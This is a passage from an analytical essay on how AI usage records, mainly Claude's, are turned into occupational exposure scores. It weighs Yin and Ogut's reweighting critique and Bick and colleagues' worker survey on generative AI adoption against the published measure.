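Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to the channels' users, because both channels have the same models and classifier. But much API traffic comes from automated software, so the channels differ in their tasks as well as their users.

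### The projections test

Yin and Ogut also repeated Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison with the government's employment projections. They found that projected ten-year employment growth was 0.70 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of observed exposure.

This matches the published result of 0.6 points for every 10 points of exposure. Steele and Cruz give the standard deviation of the scores as 0.12, or 12 points, so the published slope implies a difference of 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 points for one standard deviation. Rounding can account for the remaining 0.02.

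After reweighting, the association falls 45%, from 0.70 to 0.38, but remains statistically significant. Yin and Ogut treat the two numbers as bounds on the true association. This is valid only if selection within occupations distorts the result in the same direction as selection between them. They find this plausible, because early users probably pick the tasks where AI helps most, but say current data can't confirm it.

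Replacing observed exposure with another company's measure changes the result far more. An increase of one standard deviation in the Copilot score is associated with 1.50 points less projected growth, while the same increase in ChatGPT use is associated with 1.74 points more. The ChatGPT figure deserves little weight because OpenAI's data are divided into only five broad groups of occupations. The Copilot figure is more informative. It has the same sign as the published result and is twice as large, so the negative association doesn't depend on Claude's customers alone.

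### Whether the correction fits the published formula

Yin and Ogut describe observed exposure as β weighted by each occupation's share of Claude conversations. In their model, a platform's score for an occupation is:

score = ψ × true exposure + error from selection within the occupation + random noise

If the score worked this way, an occupation with ten times its fair share of conversations would have a score about ten times too high, and dividing by ψ would correct it.

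The published score works differently, because a task's usage matters only in whether it reaches a threshold. The problem is in the correction. Yin and Ogut do appear to start from the published scores, since the average (0.076) and the maximum (0.745) both match.

Dividing the scores of single jobs by the ψ of their whole occupational group gives a rough idea of what goes wrong. Programmers fall from 75% to 8% when divided by their group's ψ of 9.5. A hypothetical restaurant job with one small covered task and a score of 5% would rise to 63% when divided by its group's ψ of 0.08, putting it far above programmers. Cooks score zero, so dividing leaves them at zero, even though they are among the workers whose AI use Claude's records are most likely to miss.

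Other figures in the study also point to a mismatch. The version of observed exposure with February 2026 usage has a maximum of 1.07, which the published formula can't produce. Yin and Ogut report that customer service representatives rise 145 places after reweighting, although the published score already ranks them second. The chart of these changes labels the starting ranking as Claude.ai conversation share, which is a different measure.

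Yin and Ogut compared the most exposed quarter of occupations from Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment test with the top quarter by Claude.ai conversation share. They divided the number of occupations in both groups by the number in at least one, and got 0.19. Two quarters picked at random would give about 0.14. The overlap with the Copilot score was higher, at 0.28. The first two rankings both use Claude usage data, so most of the disagreement between them must come from the formula rather than from who uses Claude.

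A correction that suits the published score would adjust the record counts before applying the threshold. Dividing a programming task's 50,000 records by 9.5 leaves about 5,300, still well above the threshold. A restaurant task with 20 records would rise to 250 and pass it. Programmers' scores would hardly change, scores in underrepresented occupations would go up, and fewer workers would be in the zero-exposure group. The adjustment would also multiply any classification errors among those 20 records, so it would need checking. Only Anthropic could make the full adjustment, because it doesn't publish counts below 15.

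The sizes of Yin and Ogut's corrections, 93% and 45%, therefore may not apply to observed exposure. Their simulation of a $10 billion retraining fund, in which 39% of the money goes to well-paid occupations with many graduates, does not apply either, because it distributes the money in proportion to Claude.ai conversation shares. Observed exposure would distribute it differently.

Several of their criticisms do carry over:

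- A low score can reflect low use of Claude instead of low use of AI.
- A threshold does nothing about selection within occupations.
- The automated share of a task depends on Anthropic's mix of customers. If one large retailer started sending its customers' complaints to Claude through the API, the score for that task could move toward 1 with no change at any other retailer.

### What workers say they use AI for

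A survey can include people who never use AI, while an AI company's usage records can't. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that closely follows the Current Population Survey. The researchers ran four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each.

They identified each worker's occupation, then showed the worker that occupation's ten most important O\*NET activities. These are the "detailed work activities" that human raters labeled for β, and they are broader than O\*NET tasks. Workers selected the activities they do in their job, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. An activity's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who use AI for it.

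By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only about one in six. Among work activities, adoption is highest for reading documents to gather technical information, at 61%, and is zero for several others, including driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients.

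The three occupations with the highest observed exposure look quite different in the survey:

| Occupation | Observed exposure | Workers who use generative AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 81.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 26.7% |

The columns measure different things, so they needn't agree. A company can have Claude answer customers' emails through the API while its human representatives never use an AI tool. The survey would miss this, along with anyone who had already lost their job to such a system, and both are serious omissions for a study of displacement. But the survey does show that the 70% is not the share of representatives who work with AI.

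Yin and Ogut put answers from the survey's 2024 rounds into the projections regression and found that occupations where more workers used AI had faster projected growth, by 1.67 points per standard deviation. Occupations with higher observed exposure had slower projected growth. The clerical jobs may also explain this difference, because customer service and data entry have high observed exposure, low reported use and weak projected growth. The regression with survey data covers only 270 occupations, some with as few as five respondents, so the exact size of the association is uncertain.

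### How much of the imbalance is real

Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as a product of three things:

chats = task's share of all work × adoption rate × chats per use

Dividing by employment, as ψ does, roughly removes the first factor. The result still combines the adoption rate, which is real information about AI use, with how much people chat and which company's product they choose.

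For computer and mathematical work, ψ is about 120 times as high as for food preparation. In the survey's 2024 rounds, 46% of computer and mathematical workers had used generative AI at work in the previous week, compared with 7.5% of food preparation workers. That difference accounts for a factor of about six, which leaves a factor of about 20 unexplained. Programmers may also have more conversations per person, prefer Claude to its competitors, or get credit for code that people in other occupations write.

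So differences in adoption explain part of ψ, but ψ is far too large for them to explain all of it. Reweighting removes the part due to adoption along with the rest. This makes sense for Yin and Ogut, who define true exposure as the share of work that AI *could* do or assist. But Massenkoff and McCrory want to know where people already use AI, so for their purpose reweighting removes too much.

Some evidence suggests that capability ratings track workers' adoption of AI better than chat records do. Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between an occupation's β and its adoption rate, and 0.70 for the upper bound, γ. Yin and Ogut found no correlation above 0.41 between reported use and any measure based on a platform's records. The studies used different survey rounds, occupational categories and types of correlation, so the gap may be smaller in a direct comparison. If the gap held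 up, it would weaken the case that adding Claude data brings a score closer to actual use, at least for use that workers are aware of.

The survey also suggests that Claude's users could differ greatly from other workers in the same occupation. A worker's occupation explains less than 20% of the variation in whether they use AI. Among people doing the same activity, some use AI for nearly everything and others for nothing, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the difference. Bick and colleagues found signs that experience matters, since people who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more activities than newer users with similar jobs.

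### When the classifier doesn't know the job

Bick and colleagues also compared the AI uses people reported in the survey with chat records from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. They sorted the uses from all four sources into 332 activities and compared each activity's share of the total. The survey's correlation was 0.34 with Claude, 0.11 with ChatGPT and 0.10 with Copilot. Rank correlations, which are less affected by very common activities, were higher, at 0.57 with Claude, 0.40 with ChatGPT and 0.35 with Copilot.

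The ten most common activities make up 46% of use in the Claude data and 22% in the survey, so use is much more concentrated in the Claude data. One activity, designing computer systems or applications, accounts for 61% of the total squared difference between the two.

The researchers attribute much of this to classification. O\*NET descriptions combine an action with its purpose, and the purpose is often unclear from the chat alone. If an economics professor asks for help analyzing data, the correct activity is researching topics in their field, but the classifier may choose analyzing data to identify trends, which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors. In the ChatGPT data, more than 15% of chats are classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this activity.

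Bick and colleagues name Massenkoff and McCrory among the researchers whose measures are "likely inaccurate" for this reason, but they did not test observed exposure. Their Claude data come from the March 2025 release, which predates the work filter and has no API records.

The usage threshold partly protects the score from this problem, because chats beyond the threshold don't raise a task's score. But those chats are still missing from the tasks where they belong. The professor's research task could fall short of 100 records because some of its conversations were assigned to statisticians' tasks, and it would then get no credit for the chats it did have.

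### How ChatGPT use differs

Claude is not the AI product that most workers use. Among 1,785 people who used AI at work in the survey's 2024 rounds, 73% used ChatGPT, 46% used Google's Gemini and 12% used Claude. (People could name several, and these figures are two years old.)

Steele and Cruz compared Claude and ChatGPT use across O\*NET's 41 broadest work activities. Thinking creatively, working with computers and documenting information rank high for both. ChatGPT users also often want help with making decisions and with getting and interpreting information, while teaching, consulting and advising rank high among Claude's uses. People rarely use either product for negotiating, caring for others or managing teams.

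Some of the contrast between the ChatGPT and Claude figures may come from how they were compiled. The ChatGPT figures cover only use at work, while students could account for much of the teaching in the Claude figures. Steele and Cruz also estimated ChatGPT's figures for four activities from those for similar activities.

If the ChatGPT pattern is right, Claude's records probably understate AI use in jobs that mostly involve weighing information and deciding what to do, such as management. Adding ChatGPT records would help most with tasks that now fall below the threshold. It would change little for programming, because those tasks already count.

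### The case for usage logs

Yin and Ogut want researchers to keep using chat records, which show what people do with AI in more detail than any survey. Even with four rounds combined, Bick and colleagues surveyed only 13,920 employed people across hundreds of occupations, and they report adoption rates for occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With 20 respondents, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 points. Sampling error may explain why construction equipment operators (61%) and laundry workers (49%) appear to use AI heavily. The survey also covers only ten activities per occupation and relies on people noticing that a product contains AI.

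Logs have none of these limits. They can record a rare task, and they show whether someone handed it to Claude or worked on it with Claude, the distinction Massenkoff and McCrory most want to capture. Massenkoff and McCrory also use a threshold, which reduces the effect of differences in usage volume between occupations.

Massenkoff and McCrory say their measures "can readily incorporate other usage data", and Yin and Ogut show why this should help. Each company's records have their own selection errors, and averaging the records cancels some of these errors unless the companies all err in the same way. If two companies' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance of the error by a quarter. The benefit is smaller if both companies attract a disproportionate number of programmers.

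For that to happen, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft would have to publish records as detailed as Anthropic's. Since releasing the ChatGPT data that Steele and Cruz used, OpenAI has published more detailed figures covering 332 activities, still far fewer than O\*NET's roughly 18,000 tasks.

Pooled records would still omit the 55% of workers who don't use generative AI for their job. Yin and Ogut recommend linking logs to representative surveys of adoption. As a first attempt, a researcher could use the indexes that Bick and colleagues have published to report each occupation's adoption rate next to its observed exposure, then look closely at jobs where one is high and the other is low, starting with customer service.
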